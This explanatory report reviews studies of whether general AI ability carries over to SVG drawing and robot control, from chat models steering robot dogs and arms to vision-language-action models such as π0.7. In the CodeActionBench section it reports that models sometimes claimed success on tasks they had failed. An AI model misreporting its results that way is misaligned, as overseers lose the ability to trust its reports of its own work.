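That last label is too harsh. The test compares each drawing with a single reference picture, and the description leaves some of that picture's details open, so even an excellent designer would score well below 1. But the models also made real errors. In one example, every model ignored an instruction to use a black background. Beyond SVG, Deganutti and colleagues found that current models are weak at reasoning about complex page layouts and recognising fine typographic details.

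### How much of the gap was missing practice?

On VectorGym, the small Qwen model began 14.4 points behind Gemini 3 Pro, and training on about 6,500 files closed half of that gap. RULER greatly improved a model's drawings without showing it any example drawings. As with the quick gains in mathematics, most of the necessary knowledge was probably already in the models. Before this training, Qwen3-8B's files already rendered about 90% of the time.

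When Ran and colleagues dropped the rubric criteria for subject and parts from the reward, the score on illustrations fell from 0.693 to 0.623. Dropping the criteria for shape and composition lowered it to 0.580. This suggests that the model already had a fair idea of what belongs in a picture, and that training mainly improved its handling of shape and composition.

These gains fit the local-competence hypothesis, which implies that models draw badly because developers have not trained them to draw. They are also compatible with the general-ability hypothesis, since even a model with strong general skills could benefit from training. But they limit how much general ability can explain. If it were the main factor, two days of training should not have been enough for a small model to overtake a much larger related model.

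The remaining gap is harder to explain. On sketches, the trained model scores 46, far below Gemini 3 Pro's 72. Rodriguez and colleagues take this as a sign of a limitation that more data or a larger model would not remove. Gemini's lead could also come from Google's own investment in SVG or from greater general ability.

SVGenius offers weak evidence that general reasoning helps. Chen and colleagues concluded that training models to reason improved their work with SVG more than increasing their size did, but the results are mixed. On questions about visible properties of complex drawings, a 32-billion-weight Qwen model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 scored 42%, while an ordinary Qwen model with 72 billion weights scored 24%. On questions about the meaning of the same drawings, the smaller model scored 38% and the larger one 51%. The smaller model also repaired fewer badly broken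 files. The two models differ in more than their reasoning, so this is not a controlled test of transfer.

### Does practice at one kind of drawing help with others?

The trained skill carries over to new collections of pictures. Liu and colleagues tested their model on three sets of emoji, icons and illustrations from outside its training data, and it copied them more accurately than other specialised SVG models did. VectorGym and RULER used test pictures from the same collections as their training data, so they do not show whether the skill carries over.

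It is less clear whether practice at one SVG task improves another. Rodriguez and colleagues trained on all four of their tasks together, so any of the gains could have come from direct practice. Measuring transfer would require leaving a task out of training, for example by training on sketches and descriptions and testing on edits. In SVGenius, two older specialised models, IconShop and StarVector, did reasonably well at the tasks they were built for and failed at others. This is only weak evidence against transfer, because these models may be unable to follow other kinds of instruction at all.

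Other drawing languages would be a stricter test. Deganutti and colleagues tested models on Lottie, a format for animated vector graphics. Working from text alone, the best model reached a frame similarity of 0.362, about half the figure for still SVG pictures. Part of the difference must arise because motion is harder to produce, but Lottie files are probably also much rarer than SVG files in pretraining data.

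Liang et al. and Liu et al. both expect their methods to work for other kinds of visual code, but they trained and tested only on SVG. Even if the methods do work, applying them to a new format would mean training again. To test transfer, researchers could train a model on SVG alone and then ask it for the same pictures in TikZ, a language for figures in scientific papers. Vertical coordinates normally increase upward in TikZ but downward in SVG, so a model that had only memorised which SVG coordinates score well would draw the pictures upside down.

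## A general-purpose chat model in control of robot bodies

An SVG picture stays still while a model corrects it, but a robot arm takes seconds to finish a movement, and a legged robot can fall over before the model has written its next command. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a chat model's ability carries over to these conditions. They gave twelve models from five companies control of several robot bodies, without training any of the models for robotics. Anthropic published the results in July 2026, and newer models have since done much better on similar tasks.

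### The robots and the control interfaces

The simplest tasks were toy problems in a physics simulator, such as keeping a pendulum upright or making a one-legged hopper move at a given speed. Harder tasks used simulations of two legged robots, the 12-joint Unitree Go2 robot dog and the 29-joint Unitree G1 humanoid. For manipulation, Berman and colleagues used a simulated seven-joint arm and 40 kitchen tasks from a benchmark called LIBERO, such as putting a plate on the stove. They also drove a physical Go2 around an office.

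The models controlled these bodies through four interfaces:

| Interface | What the model produces | What makes the fast corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | One command at a time, such as a torque for each joint or a small movement of the gripper | The model |
| Written controller | A Python program that turns sensor readings into commands | The program |
| Training a policy | A reward, a network and a schedule for reinforcement learning | The policy that comes out of the training |
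| Supervising a policy | Instructions to an existing policy, or changes to the movements it proposes | A policy that other people trained |

The pendulum shows how much the interface matters. A program that keeps it upright can be as short as one line:

`torque = −20 × angle − 4 × angular velocity`

Suppose the pendulum leans 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) to the right and is falling at 0.2 radians per second. The torque is then −2 − 0.8 = −2.8, a push to the left. The first term pushes the pendulum back towards vertical, and the second slows it down so it doesn't swing past. The numbers 20 and 4 are made up for this example, and good values depend on the pendulum. A model needs some physics to write and tune this line, but a computer can then run it hundreds of times a second. Under direct control, the model has to produce each torque value itself.

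### Why the simulator had to wait

Balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second, but the models needed 2.5 to 5 seconds to produce each command, even without extended reasoning. At three seconds per command, a model would be about 250 times too slow.

Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulator while a model prepared its next command. Their direct-control results for the toy problems and legged robots are an upper bound on what the models might do if they ran 200 to 400 times faster. The arm needed no pause because it stays where it is between commands.

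### Toy problems and legged robots

The overall score rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview, the best model in the study. This score is an average across bodies and tasks, excluding the navigation tests. Because it mixes interfaces, it doesn't show where the improvement came from. Models improved most consistently with the high-level interfaces. Direct control improved too, but some new models were no better at it than their predecessors.

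The pendulum and the hopper are standard exercises, so pretraining data probably includes many solutions to them. Berman and colleagues invented a game, TwinFlipper, that could not have been in any model's pretraining data. The model controls the flippers of a pinball machine and earns points for the time the ball spends above a certain height without touching anything. A series of controlled bounces keeps the ball up for much longer than hitting it as hard as possible, which is an obvious strategy.

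Every model did poorly at TwinFlipper under direct control. When the models wrote controllers instead, newer Claude models beat older ones, but only after several tries. First attempts were about equally good on average across models, with Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 very slightly ahead. If the newer models had simply known more physics, their first attempts should have improved too. Instead, they got better at learning from a failed attempt and changing strategy, which should carry over to new tasks if the general-ability hypothesis is right.

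Nearly all models did worse at training a policy than at writing a controller, because training requires several good design decisions before any result appears. GPT-5.4 was an exception on TwinFlipper, where it was the only model that consistently trained a competent policy.

The models also did much better on the robot dog when they wrote a controller than when they controlled it directly. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview wrote programs that balanced it for nearly two seconds, which Berman and colleagues considered long enough to show stable balance. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote similarly good programs but were far behind when they set the motors themselves. The models could probably work out a general rule for balancing but could not calculate one correct set of torques after another. Slow reactions cannot explain the difference, because the simulator waited for the models to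 respond.

These successes were fragile. Only a few models balanced the dog robustly on the first attempt. Opus 4.6 never got it to stand when the starting positions included lying on its back. No model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor, although newer ones were better at keeping it upright.

### The arm

Direct control of the arm required less precise timing but more accurate vision. After each movement, the model received images and readings from the gripper's force sensors, but never the objects' coordinates. It had to find the plate, line up the gripper, close it, carry the plate and release it in the right place.

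Mythos Preview succeeded in 11 of 200 trials (5.5%), and several models never succeeded, though newer models got further before failing. Opus 4.6 touched and grasped objects more often than Mythos Preview, but made more mistakes and completed fewer tasks.

### Supervising a trained policy

A chat model can also share control of the arm with another model. Berman and colleagues paired each chat model with MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model (VLA) that had learned to move robot arms. At each step MolmoAct proposed a movement, and the chat model could accept, edit or replace it.

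On the 40 kitchen tasks, every chat model did far better with MolmoAct than without it, but worse than MolmoAct did alone. A supervisor can lower a policy's success rate even if the share of failures it rescues is larger than the share of successes it spoils. For example, if a policy succeeds in 80% of trials, and its supervisor rescues half of the failures but spoils a quarter of the successes, the success rate falls to 60% + 10% = 70%. A supervisor should therefore mostly leave a good policy alone. The best supervisors kept most of MolmoAct's performance but still did substantially worse than MolmoAct alone, while older models lost most of it. Mythos Preview was the best at controlling the arm directly, but it did worse than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 as a supervisor because it overrode good proposals too often.

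The results were different on three new tasks in the same kitchens. MolmoAct never completed these tasks alone. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than that, and Mythos Preview solved a substantial share of the trials. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 followed MolmoAct about as closely as they had when it was right, so their earlier deference wasn't good judgement. The gains are uncertain because each model had only 36 trials. These tasks also couldn't show whether a supervisor would make MolmoAct fail where it would otherwise have succeeded.

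Berman and colleagues conclude that safety tests of a chat model in isolation understate what it can do with a robot, because anyone who deploys the model would probably connect it to a trained controller. A test of transfer can overstate the chat model's own ability if it includes the grasping skill that MolmoAct learned from robot data.

### Why the models failed

To find out what was holding the models back, Berman and colleagues gave them extra help. One tool was a cursor, a small red cross that the model could move over the gripper camera's image to identify an object and get its distance. On a set of ten tasks, the cursor raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%, and it helped every other model too. Depth maps, which are images showing the distance to everything in view, made almost no difference.

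The same happened on eleven navigation tasks, such as finding the way through a maze, in which models steered the robot dog by sending speeds to a trained walking policy. A compass reading in degrees improved results in every configuration, while a depth image slightly hurt the stronger models. This supports the text-and-code hypothesis, since models benefited more when a tool gave them one relevant measurement as a number than when they received a picture containing the same kind of information.

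The models' vision is improving, however. When Berman and colleagues replaced the camera images with detailed written descriptions, older Claude models did better and newer ones did slightly worse. The newer models were therefore getting useful spatial information from the images that was missing from the descriptions.

Extra reasoning mostly didn't help. On the navigation tasks, Opus 4.6 scored between 37.8 and 40.4 out of 100 whether it used no reasoning, a budget of 20,000 tokens or the maximum setting. On the toy problems, newer models got worse with more reasoning. There were exceptions, including Mythos Preview, whose navigation scores ranged from 40.2 to 54.1. Reasoning had helped some models draw better pelicans, probably because a model knows the exact coordinates of every shape it has written. When it controls a robot, it may misjudge the distance to a cup, and further calculation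 then starts from the wrong number.

Practice also had limited effects. In one test, the models received a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to write all the movement commands in advance, with no camera. Most failed at first but improved with practice, and Mythos Preview did well after one run. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 succeeded even after twenty practice runs. They had learned one sequence of commands rather than how to plan a route.

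On the physical robot dog, every model failed to complete a loop of the office corridors. Some walked the robot past the opening where it should have turned. Others continued as if they had turned when they hadn't, or turned too far and went back the way they came. In another run, Opus 4.6 detected a small trash can directly ahead, wrongly placed it safely to the left, and walked the robot into it. The robot dragged the can for a couple of metres.

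### Programming a robot dog and a drone

Models are much better at the software work that robots require. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a day in August 2025 when eight Anthropic researchers with little robotics experience, in two teams of four, tried to make robot dogs fetch beach balls. Only one team could use Claude, and it took about half as long on the tasks that both teams completed. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors, where much of the advice online was wrong. Two teams are too few for a precise estimate, and the team without Claude had lost a tool its members used every day.

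At that time, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the work without people. By June 2026, Opus 4.7 could do most of it. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that it finished four tasks in under ten minutes, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without. A researcher plugged in the laptop and approved its commands. Opus 4.7 wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude. But its program for fetching the ball failed, as the people's programs had. It could position the robot behind the ball but not control the push.

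Ilie and colleagues add that this progress did not come from a concerted effort to improve Claude at robotics. If so, Project Fetch is good evidence of transfer, because the improvement must have come largely from more general training. But the skills did not have to transfer far, since finding the right driver and decoding a video stream are ordinary programming tasks, and the manufacturer's software controlled the robot's walking.

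Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* found a similar pattern in the harder task of flying a small drone through an office, finding a person from a photograph and following them. Andon Labs divided the task into five parts and compared 15 models with algorithms its staff had built with help from coding agents. Claude Fable 5 matched or beat these algorithms on four parts in its best runs, but on only three on average. It followed a person more closely than the staff's algorithm did.

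The exception was building a 3D map from video, where the best score was about 47% of the reference. Errors in the map affected the parts that depended on it, and Fable 5 flew the real drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. The model's spatial weakness persisted even when it wrote all the software in advance and had time to test it.

### Programming an arm

Language models have been used to control robots through code for several years. In systems such as *Code as Policies* (2023), a model writes a short program that calls functions for perception and movement. Lyu, Jiang and colleagues point out in *CodeActionBench* (2026) that such systems often give the model object locations or ready-made grasps, which are some of the hardest parts of the problem. According to *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026), high-level functions helped small models most on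 CaP-X, a benchmark of coding models on robot tasks.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method that made models good at mathematics, also applies to robot control, because a physics simulator can check whether a program made the robot move a cup. CaP-X used these checks as rewards, according to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks*.

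In CodeActionBench, models had to find the objects themselves. They received ordinary camera images and could request the position in space of a point in an image, but they had to supply the geometric assumptions used to calculate it. They wrote programs or single commands to move a simulated two-armed robot through 25 tasks, with three attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 73.3% of attempts, Claude Opus 5 in 49.3%, and the weakest model in 2.7%. Astra used a different harness from most other models, but this probably doesn't explain its lead, since Opus 5 scored almost the same in two harnesses.

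Weaker models usually failed before the gripper reached the right place. Astra and Opus 5 more often got there and then dropped the object or placed it badly. Models also sometimes reported success when they had failed, as Opus 5 did in 13 of its 38 failures in the common harness and Astra did in 3 of its 20. Each task always used the same starting scene, so these results provide little evidence of how well the programs would work if the table were rearranged.

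### GPT-6 Astra commands an arm

Several later studies give newer models direct control of an arm, though none repeats the tests in *Claude plays robotics* exactly. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for two arms. At each turn, the model used camera images without depth information to choose positions and angles for the grippers. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 trials, more than any of the 40 policies on the public leaderboard, all of which had been trained on robot data. GPT-5.5 had a success rate of 0.9% with the same interface.

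The table compares Astra's success rates, in percent, with those of DM0.5, the best of the trained policies.

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0 | 2.1 |
| Generalisation to new conditions | 30.5 | 11.0 |
| Memory | 38.7 | 47.4 |
| Long sequences | 8.3 | 19.5 |
| Precision | 4.0 | 16.8 |

Astra did better than the trained policies when the instructions were hard to interpret, but worse when the movements were hard to execute. In one task, the robot has to pick out the tile that matches an opponent's. Astra identified the right tile but never completed the task, while the best trained policy succeeded 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also gave Astra an advantage over the trained policies by providing it with a written description of each task and its scoring.

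Seeing one demonstration of the task lowered Astra's success rate on 340 matched trials, from 22.9% to 17.9% when the demonstration was in images and gripper positions, and to 12.9% when it was in text. This may be because Astra copied positions from the demonstration that were wrong for the new scene. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) found that Astra could adapt its strategy from demonstrations, but the benefit depended on how the researchers presented them.

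The improvement over the July results is clearest on tasks derived from LIBERO. In *AgentRoboCritic*, Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested Astra on LIBERO-MAX, a version that changes the scenes to see whether policies adapt. Astra succeeded in 98% of 64 trials. The July success rate was 5.5%, but the two tests used different tasks and interfaces, so the rise is not all due to the model.

Astra's individual actions were much less reliable than its final results. Only half of them achieved their stated goal, and it used about 100 per trial. It succeeded by detecting failures and trying again. Across 12 benchmarks, it eventually recovered from 58% of its failed actions, but from only 36% of those in which it misaligned an object it was holding. The most common failures were in grasping, typically because the gripper closed slightly too high or too far to one side. Choosing the wrong object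 accounted for just 0.2% of failures. These figures come from Astra's own assessment of its actions, which matched human labels for success or failure 79% of the time. Agreement rose above 90% when people reconsidered the disputed cases.

### Physical arms

Real arms can sag and overheat, unlike simulated ones. Zhang and colleagues stopped testing Astra on real arms after it repeatedly gave unsafe commands, some of which damaged the equipment. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of nine models on six RoboDojo tasks with real arms, using added software that limited how far an arm could move at once. Each model had 40 actions per trial and received partial credit, for example 25% for putting the first of three objects into a safe.

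Gemini 4 Argon had the best average score, 48.4%, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. Most of this was partial credit, and few trials ended with a completed task. The stronger models were better at compensating for physical imperfections and at checking their work. When a gripper pinched the thin wall of a bowl, its sensor gave almost the same reading as when the gripper was empty. The stronger models checked their grip by lifting the bowl, while the weaker ones often let go of a bowl they were already holding.

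The best score doubled every 54 days between July and October 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 36 to 60 days. This rate cannot last on the same test, because a score of 48% can double only once more. Astra also graded the trials from video, even though it was one of the models compared. Still, an experiment by Jia and colleagues, summarised by Leet and colleagues, suggests that slow control can be quite reliable. With tens of minutes per task and the option to write code, Astra succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight settings on real arms, which included folding towels and throwing at a target.

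### Did general ability reach the arm?

The jump from GPT-5.5 to Astra looks like transfer, but OpenAI may have trained Astra on robot tasks. Zhang and colleagues did no such training themselves and don't know whether OpenAI did. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon reached similar scores on real robot arms within weeks, so either three companies trained their models for robotics at about the same time, or broader improvements carried over. Learning to use computers is one possible source of those improvements, since finding the coordinates of a button in a screenshot is similar to locating a cup.

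The skill that improved is also narrower than the term "direct control" suggests. In these tests, the models chose where the gripper should go, and conventional software calculated the joint angles needed to put it there, a step called inverse kinematics. For example, if an arm has two 30-centimetre segments and the gripper has to be 42.4 centimetres from the shoulder, the elbow must bend to a right angle, because 30² + 30² is about 42.4². The calculation is harder with six or seven joints, but still routine for software.

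Models do worse without this help or with more complicated bodies. *Embo-Harness* (2026) reports a zero-shot success rate of 20.0% when frontier models command the joints directly. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), three leading models completed 18% to 35% of the easier tasks with fixed arms, and their success rates were lower on robots with more joints. All three failed every task in the main test set, which represents realistic physical work.

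The newer results count against a strict form of the text-and-code hypothesis, because Astra had to judge positions in space from images and correct its movements as it went. But they support a weaker form, since models now control a robot well when they can write a destination as a few numbers and the robot holds still until the next command. None of these studies shows a chat model balancing a humanoid or catching a falling cup by controlling the robot's joints in real time.

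In *Robot-Use Agents*, MIT's Isola (2026) lists three older objections to controlling robots with language models: slow responses, poor spatial intelligence and weak physical understanding. Isola thinks all three are weakening, but still counts slowness and unreliability as limits. On the real robot arms, Astra at its fastest setting took 1.1 minutes and cost $4.51 per completed step of a task. Gemini 4 Argon took so long to reason that arms sometimes overheated while holding a position.

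*Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) reports that in one hour of direct control by Astra, the robot moved for only 2 minutes and 40 seconds. In another run, Astra gave guidance while a policy on a local computer generated the movements, and the robot moved for just over 9 minutes.

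## Robot models built on vision-language models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) can keep a robot moving without the long pauses that slowed GPT-6 Astra, because it outputs motor commands directly instead of reasoning in text before each one. To build one, developers take a vision-language model, which has learned from web images and text, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. The web has millions of pictures of mugs but few records of the joint movements needed to lift one. Robot recordings include those movements, but for perhaps a few dozen mugs. If the web knowledge carries over, the robot should be able to lift a mug unlike any in its recordings, and to reach for it when somebody asks for "something to drink from".

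The approach dates from 2023, when Google DeepMind trained a vision-language model, RT-2, to output robot movements as tokens, and the Open X-Embodiment project pooled recordings from many laboratories' robots. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, April 2026) describes a more capable successor built at the company Physical Intelligence.

### From camera images to joint movements

π0.7 has about 5 billion weights. Four billion of them form the backbone, which began as Gemma 3, an open-weight vision-language model from Google. Another 860 million form the action expert, a smaller network that produces the movements.

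In each cycle, the backbone receives a text prompt, the positions of the robot's joints, and up to four camera views, including one from each wrist, with frames from the previous few seconds. It converts these into lists of numbers that represent the scene and the request. The action expert uses those numbers to produce a chunk of 50 commands, each with a target for every joint. Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second of movement. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 commands before it switches to a new chunk based on fresh images, so it can correct its movements two or three times a second.

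π0.7 predicts a chunk in 38 to 127 milliseconds, while a chat model takes seconds to produce a single command. It prepares the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one, so the arm keeps moving. It can also set the joint angles itself, without the inverse kinematics that Astra relied on.

### Flow matching

Recordings of the same task can differ. One operator may steer the gripper around the left side of a bottle and another around the right. A network that learned to output the average of the two would drive the gripper straight into the bottle. Flow matching avoids this by training the action expert to turn random noise into a realistic movement. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, whose training method π0.7 uses, define the objective in this way:

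`loss = average of ‖(ω − a) − f(τa + (1 − τ)ω)‖²`

Here a is a recorded chunk of commands, and ω is noise, an equally long list of random numbers. The random fraction τ, between 0 and 1, sets the proportions of the mixture τa + (1 − τ)ω. The action expert, f, receives this mixture, τ and the backbone's numbers for the scene. Its output is an estimate of ω − a, the difference between the noise and the recorded commands. The double bars and the exponent stand for the sum of the squared errors, and the average is over many recordings, noise samples and values of τ.

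Suppose the recorded command for one joint is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and τ is 0.25. The mixture is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1, and the correct output is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. A working robot has no recording, so the model starts from fresh noise and subtracts a fifth of its estimate at each of five steps. If the noise is again −0.4 and every estimate is right, the command goes from −0.4 to −0.16, 0.08, 0.32, 0.56 and finally 0.8. Different noise can lead to the left-hand route or the right-hand one, but rarely to a path between them.

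Flow matching is also faster than generating movements as tokens. An earlier Physical Intelligence model that generated movements one token at a time took about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of movement.

### Protecting what the backbone learned from the web

To reduce the loss, the training program calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change each weight needs. The action expert starts with random weights, so its early errors are large and have little to do with the backbone. If its gradients also flow into the backbone, they change weights the model needs to recognise a spoon or interpret an instruction. Driess and colleagues give an example of the damage. They told a robot to put a spoon in a bin, and π0, an early model trained this way, picked up a piece of trash instead.

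Freezing the backbone would protect it completely, but Driess and colleagues found that a robot with a frozen backbone never folded a shirt successfully. A backbone trained only on web data doesn't extract enough of the visual detail that precise movement requires. The researchers instead blocked the action expert's gradients from reaching the backbone and trained the backbone to predict the same movements as compressed tokens. They also kept training it on ordinary questions about images. The robot never uses the movement tokens, but predicting them teaches the backbone what matters for control.

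With this method, a model learned to clear a table about as well as π0 in less than a seventh of the training steps, and it followed instructions more reliably. On DROID, a public set of tabletop tasks, the advantage is less certain. The new method scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, each with a margin of error of 0.09.

In the same experiments, Driess and colleagues directly tested transfer from web data. They trained versions of the model with and without ordinary questions about web images, then asked a mobile robot to put objects into a drawer. None of the objects had appeared in its training. The versions trained on web data were better at targeting the requested object, although that data contained no robot movements.

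### Prompts that describe how to do a task

Developers usually discard recordings of clumsy or failed attempts so that the robot doesn't learn to imitate them. Ai and colleagues kept these recordings to train π0.7 and labelled them with the length of the attempt, its quality from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in a given part of the recording. When π0.7 controls a robot, its prompt specifies a quality of 5, no mistakes, and a duration shorter than about 85% of the recordings of that task.

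The prompt can also contain a subtask, such as "open the fridge door" when the whole task is to clean the kitchen. A person or a second network supplies it. But a phrase like this doesn't specify where on the handle to put the gripper, so π0.7 can also receive subgoal images, which show what its cameras should see a few seconds later. A separate model with 14 billion weights generates these images in 1.25 seconds and replaces them at least every four seconds. That model learned from web images and videos as well as robot recordings, so its images are a second way for web knowledge to reach the robot. During training, Ai and colleagues randomly left out parts of the prompt so that π0.7 would work with whichever parts were available.

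### Unseen kitchens and odd requests

Ai and colleagues tested the robots in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from the training data. They used 14 scenarios, each with three to six instructions for tidying objects, opening furniture or wiping up spills. π0.7 followed a much larger share of the instructions than its predecessors π0.5 and π0.6. Throughout the paper, its success rate is often above 90% on tasks from its training and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. Ai and colleagues don't say how many trials they ran, so the precision of these figures is unclear. Six rooms are also a small sample of homes, and following a few instructions is much easier than doing weeks of housework.

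Web knowledge probably helped most with unusual wording. All three models could pick up a spoon when asked for one. π0.7 did much better when asked for the object somebody "would use to eat soup" or for the fruit on the largest plate, and it improved further with subgoal images. In another test, the robot had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although its recordings showed only the reverse. Subgoal images were critical to success. The robot could already pick up a spoon and open a fridge, so the new part was understanding these requests.

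### Folding a shirt with different arms

Most of Physical Intelligence's recordings of folding come from a pair of lightweight arms. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on folding a shirt with two UR5e arms, an industrial model that is longer, much heavier and harder to control precisely. These arms had been recorded doing other tasks, such as putting a bag into a backpack, but never handling laundry, so only the combination of task and arms was new.

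For comparison, ten people tried the same task by remote control, three times each, without a warm-up. They were among the company's most experienced operators, with an average of 375 hours of practice, but none had folded a shirt with these arms. A success required three accurate folds and full marks for neatness.

| | Success rate | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 with subgoal images | 80% | 85.6% |
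| Human operators | 80.6% | 90.9% |

Thirty human trials are too few for a close comparison, since the operators' true success rate could plausibly be from about 63% to 90%. The operators would probably also improve with an hour's practice.

π0.7 did more than replay the original movements. On the lightweight arms, operators often tilt the gripper to pin the fabric against the table. On the UR5e, the model gripped the fabric from directly above, which suits the larger arms better. It may have learned this grip from other tasks with the same arms, and combining it with the folding sequence would still be a useful form of transfer.

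How well skills carried over depended on how different the two robots' bodies were. Given recordings of several kinds of robot setting a table, even π0.5 could do the task on a robot that wasn't in those recordings. π0.7's advantage was clearest when a skill was transferred from a robot with two small arms to one with a single large arm. To put shirts in a bag, the smaller robot holds the bag open with one arm and inserts the shirt with the other. The single UR5e arm can't do that, so π0.7 lowered the shirt in from above.

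### The air fryer, with and without a coach

In the most ambitious test, a robot had to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. The company's robot data contained no recordings of this task, though similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in outside datasets. The robot earned one point each for opening the air fryer, picking up the potato, putting it in and closing the air fryer.

| What the robot received | Who or what chose the steps | Result |
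|---|---|---|
| One request for the whole task | π0.7 | Not good enough to work |
| Spoken-style instructions for each step | A person | Worked, and far better than with π0.5 or π0.6 |
| One request, after training on the coached attempts | A second network | Worked about as well as with the person |

π0.7 thus produced the right movements for an unfamiliar appliance, but it couldn't work out the sequence from a single request. Once a person had coached it through the task, Ai and colleagues used those attempts to train a second network to give the instructions. The robot could then work without help. By that stage, however, the system had trained on this very task, so its success shows how cheaply a robot can learn a new sequence of steps rather than what it can do with no practice. The coach gave only verbal instructions and never guided the arm, which is much less work than recording new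 demonstrations.

π0.7 did manage some shorter new tasks alone, including pressing the plunger of a coffee press, scooping rice into a cooker and wiping a pair of headphones. Ai and colleagues caution that their dataset is too large for anyone to be sure that a task is new. A robot might have pushed something down in the same way while doing a task with a different label. They suspect that the model mostly "remixes" skills it already has, and argue that this is what generalisation of this kind consists of.

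### What happens without the labels or the varied data

Ai and colleagues also retrained π0.7 without parts of its training recipe. In one experiment, they ranked their recordings of folding T-shirts and shorts by speed and quality, then trained separate models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings and on all of them, each with and without the labels. Without labels, adding worse recordings sometimes made the robot worse at folding. With labels, the robot kept improving as the dataset grew, even though the average quality of the recordings fell.

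In another experiment, Ai and colleagues removed a fifth of the training data. The model did much better on new short tasks when they chose that fifth at random than when they removed the fifth with the most varied tasks. The amount of data left was the same in both cases, so the difference came from variety. This fits the local-competence hypothesis, since varied data makes it more likely that a new task resembles something in the training set. It also fits the idea that variety leads a model to learn more general skills.

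π0.7's performance on familiar tasks has a simpler explanation. It made espresso, folded laundry and assembled boxes about as well as models that the company had trained specially for each job with reinforcement learning. But π0.7's own training data included recordings of those specialists at work. Removing all the recordings of earlier models at work made π0.7 slower and less successful.

### A benchmark of 23 new tasks

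Physical Intelligence designed and ran all the tests of π0.7 itself. *Exploring the Limits of Vision-Language-Action Manipulation in Cross-task Generalization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports independent tests of other models of this type. Its benchmark, AGNOSTOS, uses the RLBench simulator. Each model may train on 3,600 demonstrations of 18 tasks, then attempts 23 new tasks 75 times each. Thirteen of the new tasks share an object or a type of movement with the training tasks, and ten share neither.

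π0, released in 2024, was the best of the existing models, with a success rate of 17.5%. It succeeded in 21.7% of trials on the partly familiar tasks and 12.0% on the entirely new ones. Even that 12.0% is misleading, because it comes mostly from one task with a USB stick, which π0 completed 97% of the time. On the other nine, its average was 2.5%. Every existing model, including π0, failed completely on at least seven of the 23 tasks.

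These results don't contradict the claims for π0.7, which is three generations newer and had far more varied training. The simulator also differs from the real scenes π0 was originally trained on, and fine-tuning on 18 tasks may have made π0 less flexible. But the low scores show how little the first models of this type could do on new tasks, which is consistent with the poor results of π0.5 and π0.6 under coaching.

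Zhou and colleagues did better with a language model that had no robot training. They gave Qwen2.5-72B, a text-only model, 18 demonstrations from the training tasks, with the positions of the objects and the gripper written as numbers. The model wrote a list of gripper positions for the new task and succeeded 30.1% of the time. Unlike π0, it received the exact positions of the objects from the simulator, which was an important advantage. Still, the result supports the text-and-code hypothesis, since an ordinary language model could produce useful movements from a text description of the scene.

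Skill at mathematics did not help. A robot model built on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights had a success rate of 23.5%, compared with 9.5% for one built on a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained to imitate long chains of reasoning, much of it mathematical. The two underlying models also differ in other ways, and Huan and colleagues found that imitation can damage a model's ability to follow instructions.

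### Do better vision-language models make better robots?

If general ability carries over to robots, a backbone that is better at answering questions about images should make a better VLA. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VLM4VLA* with nine open-weight models of between 1.7 and 31 billion weights. They gave each model the same action component, which made up less than 1% of its weights, and trained all nine on the same robot data. They compared the robots' performance in three simulators with the backbones' scores on general vision-language tests.

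| Simulator | Correlation with general scores | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Calvin | 0.84 | 70% |
| SimplerEnv | −0.36 | 13% |
| LIBERO | −0.19 | 4% |

A correlation of 1 would mean that robot performance rises in perfect proportion to the general scores, and 0 would mean no such relationship. General scores therefore predicted robot performance well on Calvin, but even there the relationship reflects differences between model families more than differences in size. In the Qwen3-VL family, the version with 2 billion weights completed an average of 4.14 of the five tasks in a sequence, and the version with about 30 billion completed 4.08.

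On the other two simulators, general scores did not usefully predict robot performance. Kosmos-2, the smallest model, came last on Calvin and first on SimplerEnv. With only nine models, chance could easily produce the negative correlations, so they don't show that better vision-language models make worse robots. Even a moderate positive relationship remains possible. Each model made only 96 attempts on SimplerEnv, which gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and all nine scored between 45% and 60%. The general scores for three of the models are also rough, because Zhang and colleagues had to estimate them from fewer tests.

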